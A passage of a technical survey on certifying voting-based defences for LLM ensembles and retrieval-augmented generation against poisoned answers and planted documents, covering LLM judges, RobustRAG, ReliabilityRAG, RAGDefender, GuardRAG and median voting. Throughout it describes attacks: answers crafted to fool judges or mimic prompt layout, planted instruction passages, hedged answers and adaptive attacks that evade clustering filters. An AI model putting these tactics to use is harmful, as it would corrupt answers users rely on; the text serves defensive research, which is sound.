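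Putting all the answers in one prompt also lets a poisoned answer imitate the prompt's layout. Chen and colleagues' prompt separates the answers with numbered headings in plain text. The judge could mistake an answer containing similar headings for several answers, and so count it as several votes. An obvious precaution is to escape or remove such text before building the prompt. With Yeh and colleagues' format, a list with too many numbers would reveal the problem. Universal Self-Consistency returns only one number, so the program has no sign that the judge miscounted.

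The choice of instruction can make poisoning easier. On a summarising task, Chen and colleagues got better results by asking the model for the most detailed answer instead of the most consistent one. In a poisoned ensemble, that instruction would favour the answer that names Paris and then adds a false address for official post.

### Fixed replies, isolation and several judges

A strict reply format is useful and easy to add. If a program accepts only an exact match with one of the permitted words, it cannot mistake "no entailment" for its opposite. But a poisoned answer works by changing which permitted word the judge chooses, and a strict format doesn't prevent that. Zhao and colleagues' judges had only two possible verdicts and still accepted the empty responses. A strict format also gives the poisoner another option, since an answer that makes the judge break the format may stop the vote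 unless the program has a safe way to continue.

Isolation means showing the judge as little as possible. Pairwise prompts isolate honest pairs from the poisoned text, as described above. Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving out the question, showing the judge only the response and the reference. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate on school maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response, which is the reason *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives for one weakness of this type. But on a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Short free-text answers often make no sense without their question, so a vote on them would lose accuracy if the question were left out.

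Isolation narrows what a certificate has to cover because it leaves the verdicts between honest answers fixed. But a valid certificate must assume that every verdict involving a poisoned answer goes the way the attacker wants. Under the linking rule, one poisoned answer can then connect any two groups, however large the margin between them. The attacker can also split a group by removing an honest answer that connected its members, even if the judge makes no errors. Complete isolation would require the judge to label each answer without seeing any others, which would no longer be a grouping procedure.

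Using several judges does not give the same protection as using several shard models. A poisoned training example reaches only one shard, so the number of corrupted models has a known limit, but a poisoned answer goes to every judge, and no counting argument limits how many of them it can fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Asking one judge repeatedly is even less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, its average false-positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the worst case rose from 90.9% to 97.0%.

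*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a much larger improvement from making a judge commit to its own answer first. The judges it studied had to decide whether an answer was correct without a reference to compare it with. Their errors persisted with stronger models and with several judges, but committing to an answer first cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012. This might help a judge that is supposed to pick the majority answer but favours whichever one sounds most plausible. However, if the judge answers the question itself and then looks for shard answers that agree, its own answer can outweigh the vote.

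That would be a problem for the certificate too, because the judge has its own training data. The 2k + 1 rule covers only changes to the data that the N shard models learned from. Someone who planted a backdoor in the judge could influence every verdict without changing any shard.

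## Counting keywords and short canonical answers

A program can read each answer separately and reduce it to something easy to count, such as a few keywords, a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The vote then needs no clusterer, because the program never compares one answer with another.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a system of this kind called RobustRAG. It protects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using passages that a search engine finds. The attacker corrupts web pages rather than training data, so the passages correspond to shards. One model answers the question from each passage separately, so an attacker who controls k of the N passages controls at most k of the N answers.

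### From answers to keywords

RobustRAG works as follows:

1. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage. It replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. The program drops the "I don't know" replies. Let n be the number of answers left.
3. From each of these, it extracts the nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs in their dictionary form, plus phrases made of several such words in a row.
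4. Each keyword gets one vote from every answer that contains it, however often the answer repeats it.
5. The program keeps the keywords whose votes reach a threshold, which is the smaller of αn and β. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3.
6. The model receives the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

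An answer's keywords depend only on its own text, so they are pointwise labels, and the earlier proof for such labels applies to each keyword's count. Changing one answer can change the counts of many keywords, but each by at most one vote.

Counting keywords fixes the earlier example, in which changing one plain "Paris" removed four votes from Paris. All seven Paris answers now vote for "Paris" whatever detail follows it, so changing one leaves six votes. Answers that match only in part can also support the same keyword, since "1 October 1998" and "1998" both vote for 1998.

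The threshold, however, depends on n, so every answer affects it. Five answers give a threshold of 1, which keeps every keyword. A sixth raises it to 1.2, which removes every keyword with only one vote. An attacker can therefore delete keywords by turning an "I don't know" into an answer, and a certificate has to allow for this.

### Listing every possible outcome

Xiang and colleagues certify an answer by listing every set of keywords the attacker could produce. They mainly consider an attacker who injects k passages, which push the k lowest-ranked ones out of the search results. The other N − k answers stay the same. The procedure counts their keywords, then considers each possible number j, from 0 to k, of injected passages that produce an answer instead of "I don't know". If t is the threshold in that case, then:

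- a keyword with at least t votes always reaches the final prompt, because injected passages cannot take votes away
- a keyword with fewer than t − j votes never does, because j answers cannot add enough
- the attacker decides whether any keyword in between gets through.

If m keywords are in between, they have 2ᵐ possible subsets. The procedure runs the final prompt for each subset, scores the answers and reports the lowest score. If m is more than 15, it reports no guarantee, since even 15 keywords require 32,768 runs.

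An attacker who poisons shards replaces answers instead of injecting new ones. Xiang and colleagues cover the equivalent attack on passages by repeating the procedure for every set of k answers the attacker might remove.

Suppose eleven shard models have to say which of two companies, Alder and Birch, bought the other. Six answer "Alder bought Birch in 2019", two answer "Alder bought Birch in 2019 after a lawsuit" and three answer "Alder bought Birch in 2018". The threshold is 2.2, so a keyword needs three votes.

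| Keyword | Votes before the attack | Votes after one changed answer | In the final prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 11 | 10 or 11 | Always |
| Birch | 11 | 10 or 11 | Always |
| 2019 | 8 | 7 to 9 | Always |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 to 4 | The poisoner decides |
| lawsuit | 2 | 1 to 3 | The poisoner decides |
| Any new word | 0 | 0 or 1 | Never |

If the changed model replies "I don't know", the threshold falls to 2, but the last column stays the same. The poisoner can produce only four lists, with or without "2018" and with or without "lawsuit", so there are four final prompts to check.

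A word that appears in no honest answer can get at most k votes, so it stays out only if the threshold is above k. The published pseudocode does not check this and builds the attacker's options from keywords in the untouched answers, so it misses new words when the threshold is k or lower. With α = 0.2, one injected passage can introduce any word if no more than five passages, including the injected one, produce an answer.

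This may explain some of Xiang and colleagues' attack results. On short questions, one corrupted passage got its false answer into 9% to 15% of the responses from two 7-billion-parameter models. But an honest page may have contained the same false answer in some of these cases, and the actual code may include the missing check. A defender could avoid the problem by fixing the threshold at k + 1 or higher, which would also make the threshold independent of n.

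The procedure also starts from clean passages and needs the correct answer for scoring, so it can measure the defence on test questions but cannot certify an answer for a user. A partition ensemble could instead list every output that could result from changing at most k of the votes it received, and check that they all agree. But those outputs are free text, so the ensemble would again need a program to decide which of them mean the same thing.

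### Certified accuracy by answer format

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG in 2024 with ten passages per question and one injected passage. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG skips the keywords and takes a majority vote on the letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for biographies, which a language model scored from 0 to 100. The "certified" column gives the procedure's lower bound on the system's score under any attack with one injected passage.

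| Model and task | All passages in one prompt, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, news questions, multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, news questions, short answers | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, search queries, short answers | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5, news questions, multiple choice | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
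| GPT-3.5, news questions, short answers | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5, search queries, short answers | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

These models are old, and each test used only 100 questions (50 for biographies), so the gap between formats is more informative than the individual scores. Certified accuracy was about nine-tenths of the accuracy without an attack for multiple choice, but only 53% to 68% of it for short answers. Part of the gap exists because the options make multiple-choice questions easier.

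Changing an existing passage, which is closer to poisoning a shard, does more damage than injecting one. With Mistral-7B, certified accuracy on the news questions fell from 71% to 59% for multiple choice and from 38% to 28% for short answers.

RobustRAG's guarantee of accurate responses against a limited number of malicious documents holds only for questions that pass the procedure, which was about a third of the short-answer questions. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later defence that uses RobustRAG as a baseline, overstates the guarantee by describing RobustRAG as proven always to return accurate responses against such attacks.

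A partition ensemble would also need a trustworthy model to turn the keywords into an answer. In RobustRAG, the attacker can corrupt passages but not the model that does this. In an ensemble, a poisoner may have corrupted any of the shard models, so if one of them wrote every final answer, a single poisoned example could be enough to control the output.

### What a keyword list leaves out

In the Alder and Birch example, all eleven models give the same answer about who bought whom, but the final prompt leaves this out because "bought" is a verb and verbs are not among the keywords. Without an attack, the prompt lists "2018, 2019, Alder, Birch", and the list would be the same if every shard model had swapped the two companies. A final model that can't already answer the question has to guess, and it may write the false sentence using only words from honest answers.

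The certificate might not catch this. Xiang and colleagues count a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. If the reference is "Alder", then "Birch bought Alder" counts as correct, so false answers to all four possible prompts could pass. The procedure works with any scoring method, so a stricter one would expose the error, but the keyword list would still be ambiguous.

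Negation can disappear in the same way. Suppose every model answers "The tablets are not safe for children". RobustRAG drops particles, and spaCy, the library it uses to sort words by grammatical type, normally labels "not" as one. The final prompt then contains "child", "safe" and "tablet". "Never" survives because it is an adverb, but an alphabetical list doesn't show which word it modifies.

Synonyms split the count. If four of ten models call the highest mountain "Everest", three "Sagarmatha" and three "Chomolungma", all three names pass a threshold of 2. But if the defender raises the threshold to 5 to withstand four poisoned answers, none pass, although all ten models agree. Xiang and colleagues found in their tests that a higher threshold keeps out more poisoned words but also removes more honest ones.

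Scores drop more for longer answers. For biographies, Xiang and colleagues had the model list short phrases instead of writing sentences, and kept only phrases of more than two words because the certificate could not handle all the keywords otherwise. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, criticise RobustRAG for losing information this way, and say it performs poorly without an attack and struggles with complex text. The biography scores support this criticism, as they were 9.6 and 17.2 points lower than when all the passages were put in one prompt. The evidence for short answers is mixed, since GPT-3.5 lost 9 points on the news questions and Llama-2 gained 3.

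Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, object that RobustRAG's repeated model calls take too much computation and that its outputs are hard to combine. In Xiang's tests, keyword counting took about two to four times as long as a single prompt. Tan and colleagues replace the counts with embeddings of groups of passages and certify how far poisoned passages can move the combined embedding. This avoids splitting votes between synonyms, but it doesn't certify the answer, because contradictory answers can have very similar embeddings.

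### Answers with a standard form

If answers can be written in a standard form, a program can convert each one separately (canonicalisation) and then count exact matches. For example, "8,849 metres" and "29,032 feet" become the same number after converting feet to metres and rounding. Each label depends only on its own answer, so a margin of 2k + 1 is enough, as it is for the tool names in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment.

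Canonicalisation also prevents a poisoner's text from representing the winning group, as long as the system returns only the standard form. An answer that gives Paris and then a false address for official post counts as one vote for Paris, and the user sees only "Paris". If the system also shows one voter's explanation, the poisoned text can still reach the user.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, used this kind of vote to combine answers from different language models. They counted multiple-choice answers as the same if they chose the same option, and maths answers as the same if they were mathematically equal. They tested only tasks where an algorithm can decide whether two answers match. Each team gave about forty answers per question. Among 586 teams of similarly strong models, 92% were more accurate than a vote among the same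 number of answers from their best member alone. The average gain across all the teams was 1.33%.

Their test had no attacker, and better accuracy does not prove resistance to one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy from robustness in majority votes. A larger committee becomes more accurate if each model is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, but this alone does not make it more robust. The paper's robustness theorem requires a majority of models to keep their verdicts when the input changes, and it covers only discrete outputs that can be compared unambiguously.

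The program can still extract the wrong answer from a response. *RAGStress* (2026), a test of RAG systems with damaged sources, takes the first letter from A to D in each response. Taken literally, this rule would extract C from "Certainly, the answer is D". Such errors reduce accuracy but do not invalidate the certificate, because the program always extracts the same answer from the same text, whatever the other models answer.

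Comparing numbers in pairs, by contrast, can bring back the bridge problem. If the program matches heights up to one metre apart, 8,849 matches both 8,848 and 8,850, which do not match each other. A poisoner could merge the other votes by adding an 8,849, or split them by removing one. Rounding each number separately to the nearest ten metres avoids this, but it puts 8,844 and 8,846 in different groups.

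Mathematical equality is transitive, but a program that checks it might match two expressions to a third and still fail to match them to each other. If the program instead converts each expression once and compares the results as text, a failure can only split votes between equal expressions. These splits do happen, since the rule-based maths checker that Gupta and Joshi cite rejected some correct answers.

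For names, a fixed list of aliases can map "Sagarmatha" and "Everest" to one entry. The program should treat a name that isn't on the list as an abstention or as its own label, because if all unknown names shared the label "other", a few unrelated mistakes could form a winning group. A language model could also convert the answers, one at a time. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a poisoned answer containing instructions can change only its own label, but the model may still convert two versions of the same name differently.

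### Answers that do not reduce

An answer with several parts is harder to convert, because voting on each part separately can produce an answer that no model gave. Suppose eleven models fill in two fields, the buyer and the company it bought. Three answer that Alder bought Cedar, three that Alder bought Dogwood, and five that Elm bought Birch. Alder wins the vote for buyer 6–5 and Birch wins the vote for the company bought 5–3–3, so the system reports that Alder bought Birch.

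Treating each pair as one label avoids this, and the pair Elm and Birch wins with five votes. But each extra field gives the models another way to differ, so votes on long records scatter much as votes on whole phrases do. A fixed form works best when it has few fields and each field has few possible values.

Summaries, explanations, advice and biographies have no short canonical form. Two good summaries may choose different facts, and two sound explanations may reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. A defender could extract a verdict from each text, such as whether a treatment is safe, and vote on that, but the certificate would cover only the verdict. It would not protect against attacks like those of Xu and Ounis, which keep the verdict and corrupt the reasoning.

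Some short questions are unsuitable too. If a user asks for the name of any continent, the models may give seven different correct answers, which splits the vote even though a program can identify each answer exactly. The same happens with requests for an example, a recommendation or a title.

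## Grouping retrieved documents by contradiction or density

Two good biographies of the same person may share few facts, but they should not contradict each other. A vote can therefore count compatible answers, which need not have the same meaning. Shen and colleagues take this approach in ReliabilityRAG, which they propose in place of RobustRAG's keyword counts. As with RobustRAG, the attacker corrupts some of the documents a search engine returns.

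### The largest set without contradictions

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The program drops any document that yields "I don't know".
2. An entailment model compares every pair of answers. If it gives "contradiction" a probability of at least 0.5, the program draws a line between the two documents. The result is a contradiction graph.
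3. The program finds the largest set of documents with no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model receives the question and the full text of the selected documents, and writes the final answer.

Step 3 checks every possible subset. For 20 documents there are about a million subsets, which take milliseconds to check, but the number doubles with each extra document.

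Suppose a search for the capital of France returns seven documents, ranked 1 to 7. The first four are legitimate and give Paris as the answer, and an attacker planted the other three.

| Case | Largest set without contradictions | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents answer Lyon, and the entailment model makes no errors | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Four honest documents |
| The same, but the entailment model also marks 1 against 2 and 3 against 4 | 5, 6, 7 | Three planted documents |
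| Document 7 answers "Paris or Lyon" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | Four honest documents and one planted |

The second row shows a split. The entailment model could mark two honest documents as contradictory because they disagree about when Paris became the capital, even though the date has no bearing on the question. At most one document from each marked pair can stay, so the honest side has two members and the planted side wins.

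In the third row, the vague document contradicts nothing. It belongs to every largest set, because adding it to any set that lacks it would make that set larger. Its low rank doesn't matter, since rank only breaks ties between sets of equal size.

This merge does less damage than a bridge text under the linking rule. The Paris and Lyon answers still contradict each other, so the vague document joins the winning side without merging the Paris and Lyon groups. Contradiction graphs also solve the earlier problem in which six Paris answers split up once the plain "Paris" was gone. An answer that mentions the Seine does not contradict one that mentions the Louvre, so all six stay together and outvote the five for Lyon.

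A partition ensemble could build the same graph from its shard models' answers, and a form of the margin rule would still hold. Let s be the size of the largest consistent set. If a poisoner changes k answers, at least s − k members of that set remain, and a repeatable entailment model still labels them consistent, so the new largest set has at least s − k members. At most k of these are changed answers, so at least s − 2k are unchanged answers that were already consistent with each other. If no consistent set of s − 2k answers contained a Lyon answer before the attack, the new set can't contain an unchanged Lyon answer.

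With eight Paris answers and three Lyon answers, the guarantee covers two changed answers, the same as the ordinary margin rule. It holds even if the entailment model is inaccurate, although false contradictions make s smaller and weaken the guarantee. But up to k changed answers may still be in the selected set, and the argument does not limit their text. The guarantee also requires finding the exact largest set, which is infeasible by brute force for 50 or 500 shard models.

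### What the theorems assume

Shen and colleagues prove two results. The simpler one assumes that the entailment model is perfect, that honest answers never contradict each other, and that every malicious answer contradicts every honest one. If fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest set of documents without contradictions is then exactly the set of honest documents.

The second theorem allows errors. Suppose there are n documents, of which m are honest and at most n/5 are malicious. Let ε₁ be the chance that the entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a malicious answer. The theorem requires

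ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some μ between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1, where e is about 2.718. The probability that a malicious document gets into the largest set then shrinks exponentially as n grows.

In the proof, each false contradiction removes at most one document from the honest set, so a large honest set remains if false contradictions are rare. A malicious document can join a set that large only if the entailment model misses its contradictions with nearly all the members. The proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the malicious document is very unlikely to join.

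With ten documents, two of them malicious, and μ = ¼, the limits are about 3% for ε₁ and 23% for ε₂. The entailment model that Shen and colleagues use correctly classifies about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs and 70% of pairs written to fool such models. These scores don't measure ε₁ or ε₂, and they don't establish that the conditions hold. The proof also needs about fifteen documents at this value of μ, but the main experiments use ten.

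The theorem covers a split among honest documents only if false contradictions are rare and independent, which they may not be. If eight honest documents divide four against four over an irrelevant date, half of them drop out. The remaining four still outnumber two malicious documents, but the theorem guarantees only that no malicious document gets in, so honest evidence can still be lost.

Neither theorem covers the vague document. If ε₂ is 0.2 and errors are independent, a malicious document contradicts none of the eight honest ones about three times in a million. But a vague document avoids contradicting each of them for the same reason, its vagueness, so the probabilities cannot be multiplied. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack must diverge from the honest documents to succeed, and that this will show up as a contradiction. Their simulations cannot test this argument, because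 they also draw each line of the graph independently. In the simulations, malicious documents stay out of the largest set until there are about three among ten documents or seven among twenty.

### How the contradiction filter performs

In the main experiments, one of ten documents contains only an instruction, repeated up to ten times, to give a particular wrong answer. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini, as the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and a score out of 100 from a language-model judge for biographies.

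| Task and defence | No attack | Attack on the top-ranked document | Attack on the lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, no defence | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| News questions, RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| News questions, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Search queries, no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41 |
| Search queries, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Search queries, ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
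| Biographies, no defence | 81 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79 |

The gain is largest for biographies, where the final model reads whole documents instead of a list of keywords. These figures are scores under particular attacks, and other attacks could lower them further.

Another test suggests that detecting contradictions explains only part of the defence's benefit. Shen and colleagues reversed each verdict of the entailment model with a fixed probability, using Mistral-7B on the news questions. At a probability of one half, the verdicts carry no information, yet accuracy was 55% with the attack on the top-ranked document and 51% with it on the lowest-ranked, compared with 49% and 12% without a defence. When contradictions are assigned at random among ten documents, the largest set without a contradiction usually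 has about four, so the filter often removes the planted document by chance.

Honest majorities may also be smaller than they look, because on average only 26% of the documents retrieved for a news question contained the correct answer word for word. If only those counted as relevant, one planted document among ten would already exceed the one-fifth limit. So for tests with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the unhelpful documents with rewordings of the useful ones. With four of ten documents under attack, ReliabilityRAG then answered about 52% of the news questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%.

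For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG samples 20 random pairs of documents, favouring high-ranked ones. It answers the question from each pair and builds the graph from those 20 answers. Shen and colleagues calculate a 97.9% chance of a robust result if malicious documents hold 10% of the sampling weight. The calculation assumes that the graph step withstands any corruption of fewer than half the samples, which they have proved only for a perfect entailment model.

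They used this version to test the vague answer, with a planted document that told Mistral-7B to answer "A or B", where A was correct and B false. When the attack targeted the top-ranked of 50 documents, the planted document reached the selected set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for a plain false answer. Accuracy did not fall (57.8% against 55.2%), because the final model usually picked A when it read "A" and "A or B" together.

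However, an attacker does not have to hedge between two answers. The entailment model compares the answers, but the final model reads the documents. If a document names Paris and then gives a false address for official post, its answer contradicts none of the honest answers, and the final model still reads the false address. Shen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, in which a document produces a harmless answer when the model reads it alone but a malicious one when the model reads it with others.

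### A tight cluster as a sign of attack

Counting compatible documents fails when the planted ones are the majority. Two other defences instead assume that documents which resemble each other too closely are probably planted.

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) propose the first, RAGDefender, in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works in two stages:

1. Agglomerative clustering, which starts with every passage on its own and repeatedly joins the closest groups, divides the passages into two groups by embedding. The program also finds the five most distinctive words across the passages. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it takes the size of the larger group as the number of planted passages. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one.
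2. The program lists the most similar pairs of passages, scores each passage by how often and how strongly it appears in them, and removes the highest scorers, up to the number from stage 1.

For questions that need several passages, stage 1 instead counts the passages whose similarity to the others is above average. The filtering does not use a language model.

The choice of clustering algorithm matters because it determines how many passages the second stage deletes. K-means assigns each passage to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, while DBSCAN grows groups from dense regions and treats isolated passages as noise. In one test, planted passages outnumbered the rest four to one and GPT-4o wrote the answers. The attacker's answer got through 3% of the time with agglomerative clustering, 10% with K-means and 32% with DBSCAN. Averaged over six models, the rates were 6%, 16% and 44%.

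Kim and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence. On MS MARCO questions, with twice as many planted passages as benign ones, they made the planted passages as dissimilar as possible. The attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% without a defence. In another test, they planted ten passages for each benign one, in separate groups supporting different wrong answers. That attack succeeded 18% of the time. They do not prove that planted passages always form dense groups.

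*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) follows the same idea but removes at most one cluster. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and discards near-duplicates, meaning any passage whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked one is at least 0.98. It then measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets the clustering threshold at the middle of the largest gap. If the threshold exceeds a fixed cap, it forms no clusters. Otherwise it scores every cluster of three or more passages, giving higher scores to clusters that are large, compact and close to the question, and deletes the highest-scoring one.

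Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with ReliabilityRAG, using GPT-4o on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts. With three planted passages, the attack succeeded 16% of the time against ReliabilityRAG and 6% against GuardRAG. With five planted among ten candidates, the rates were 46% and 8%. The five-passage test falls outside the conditions ReliabilityRAG relies on, because five out of ten exceeds the limits of both of Shen's theorems.

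In the first of two adaptive tests, Jiao and colleagues wrote the five planted passages as two groups with different content, one of three and one of two. The attack succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 76% without a defence. But the filter removed 99% of the planted passages. It deletes only one cluster, and never a cluster of two passages, so it could not have removed that many if the clusterer had kept the groups apart. The attack evidently failed to separate them, so the test gives little evidence of how well the filter works against an attacker who succeeds.

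The second attacker generated 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the defence to choose the five least concentrated. The filter then removed 72% of the planted passages, the attack succeeded 23% of the time, and accuracy was 64%.

### When honest documents agree

GuardRAG also deletes correct passages that agree with each other. With no attack, it answered 90% of questions correctly from ordinary retrieved passages. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages made no difference, because the duplicate filter caught them. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages instead, accuracy fell to 72%, and the program deleted an average of 3.56 passages per question as a suspicious cluster.

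Honest and planted passages can also end up in the same cluster. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, five planted passages named Montgomery County and four honest ones named Lehigh County. All nine fell into one cluster, which the program deleted, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training.

RAGDefender's tests included little honest agreement that it could have mistaken for an attack. In two of its three question sets, each question came with one passage containing the answer and several loosely related ones. On MS MARCO, the average similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between benign ones. When stage 1 forms two groups, it always estimates that at least one passage was planted, even if none were. Kim and colleagues report that this did little harm on their data, where RAGDefender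 kept the correct passage 97% of the time.

The table shows how each approach would handle five passages about the capital of France, assuming the entailment model makes no errors and the clusterer groups passages by who wrote them. The last case comes from Kim and colleagues, whose planted passages name Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice.

| The five passages | Answer left by the contradiction graph | Answer left by RAGDefender |
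|---|---|---|
| Four honest for Paris, one planted for Lyon | Paris | Lyon |
| One honest for Paris, four planted for Lyon | Lyon | Paris |
| One honest for Paris, four planted for four other cities | That of the top-ranked passage, Marseille | Paris |

In the last case, every passage contradicts every other, so each largest set has one member and the choice among them depends only on the ranking. RAGDefender succeeds because the four planted passages are worded alike, even though they give different answers.

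Agreement among sources is evidence of truth when honest sources tend to give the same answer and adding each false source takes the attacker effort or money. But if one person can easily publish many texts, and honest texts on the subject rarely resemble each other, agreement is evidence of an attack. Retrieval from the open web can meet both of these last conditions, particularly for obscure questions with only one good page.

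A partition ensemble fits the first, because all its models answer the same question and the poisoner must poison at least one training example for each extra vote. If ten of eleven models word Paris in slightly different ways and one answers Lyon, a density filter could delete the ten. If all ten write exactly "Paris", GuardRAG's duplicate filter reduces them to one passage before clustering, and the vote is tied.

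Repetition can also make a claim seem better supported than it is when its sources are not independent. To address this, *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into single facts and links those that support or contradict each other. It merges repeated claims but keeps a list of their sources, so that paraphrases of one source don't count as independent confirmation. This works only if the program can tell which documents share an origin, and an attacker with five websites may look like five independent sources.

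In a partition ensemble, Levine and Feizi's hash partly solves this problem because it sends exact copies of a false article to the same shard, where they can influence only one vote. Reworded copies scatter across the shards, and each counts against the poisoner's budget.

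## Voting by distance, median or likelihood without clusters

A program can choose a winning answer without sorting the answers into groups. Engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s, when they built redundant software by N-version programming, in which several teams independently write a program to the same specification and a voter compares the programs' outputs. The Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) notes that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated a well-known N-version experiment with language models in place of the original 27 student programmers.

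### Numbers that agree only roughly

Computers round numbers, so two correct programs that do the same calculation in a different order may produce slightly different results. The voter therefore has to accept outputs that differ by less than some tolerance.

A tolerance does not always work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that correct programs can produce completely different outputs when they base a decision on a rounded number. Suppose a valve must shut if the pressure exceeds 100. One program calculates 99.9999 and leaves the valve open, and another calculates 100.0001 and shuts it. Both are as accurate as the arithmetic allows, but no tolerance on the final output can make "open" match "shut". Brilliant and colleagues point out that the voter may then find no consensus even though no program has failed.

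Agreement doesn't prove correctness. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, a 1987 technical report by McAllister, Sun and Vouk, models agreement and correctness separately. If the only possible outputs are "open" and "shut", any two programs that are wrong on the same input will agree.

*A theoretical investigation of generalized voters for redundant systems* (Lorczak, Caglayan and Eckhardt, 1989) studies voting rules for outputs that need not match exactly. A majority voter requires more than half of the outputs to be within a given tolerance of each other, and a plurality voter uses the largest set of outputs within that tolerance. A median voter returns the middle value and needs no tolerance.

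If three programs output 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8 and the tolerance is 0.5, the middle number matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. Each matching pair is a majority, so a majority voter could return any of the three numbers, depending on which pair it finds first and which member it picks. The median is 10.4. If the program that output 10.4 instead fails and outputs 50, no two numbers match and the majority voter has no answer. The median moves only to 10.8, while the average rises from 10.4 to 23.6.

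The median also has a simple certificate against poisoning. Suppose eleven shard models estimate a height, so the median is the sixth value in order. If a poisoner changes two of the estimates, at least six of the eleven are still no greater than the old eighth value, and at least six are no less than the old fourth. The new median must therefore lie between those two values, whatever numbers the poisoner chose. In general, k changed answers move the median by at most k places in the original order. Free-text answers have no such order, so voting on them has to rely on matches or distances between answers.

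### Counting neighbours

The simplest substitute, neighbour-count voting, scores each answer by the number of answers it matches, including itself, and returns the answer with the highest score. It forms no groups, so there are none to split or merge.

Part of the margin rule still holds. If the equivalence test is repeatable and looks at only two answers at a time, k changed answers can raise or lower the score of an unchanged answer by at most k. An unchanged answer that led another unchanged answer by 2k + 1 therefore stays ahead of it. But the poisoner may change the winning answer. In the example where one plain "Paris" linked six longer Paris answers, the plain "Paris" scores seven and wins. If the poisoner changes it to "Lyon", Lyon wins with five.

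The poisoner can also plant an answer that starts with a high score. Suppose six of eleven models give a mountain's height as 8,848 metres and five give 8,866. Answers within 10 metres of each other match, so the two heights score six and five. The poisoner changes one of the five to 8,857, which is 9 metres from both heights. It matches every answer and wins with 11 votes, although only one model gave it.

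A true distance, such as a difference in metres or the angle between two embeddings, limits this attack because it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. So if a planted answer lies within the tolerance e of two honest answers, those two are within 2e of each other. If the five models had answered 8,870, which is 22 metres from 8,848, no planted number could have matched both heights.

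The defender can turn this into a check by counting how many answers lie within 2e of any honest answer. A planted answer that matches that honest answer can score at most this count plus k. Suppose twelve of twenty models give Paris answers within e of each other, the other eight answer Lyon, and the two groups are more than 2e apart. If the poisoner changes one answer, a planted answer that matches any Lyon answer scores at most nine, while every remaining Paris answer scores at least eleven. A planted answer can still win from inside the Paris group, where it lies within e of most of the answers that support it.

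A learned entailment test has no such limit, because its verdicts need not obey the triangle inequality. Some language-model judges accept an empty response as equivalent to almost any answer. Suppose 490 of 500 models give the same answer, nine give various others and one poisoned model gives an empty response that the judge matches with everything. The 490 score 491 each and the empty response scores 500, so one poisoned vote overturns a lead of more than 480 votes.

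### The smallest ball that holds a majority

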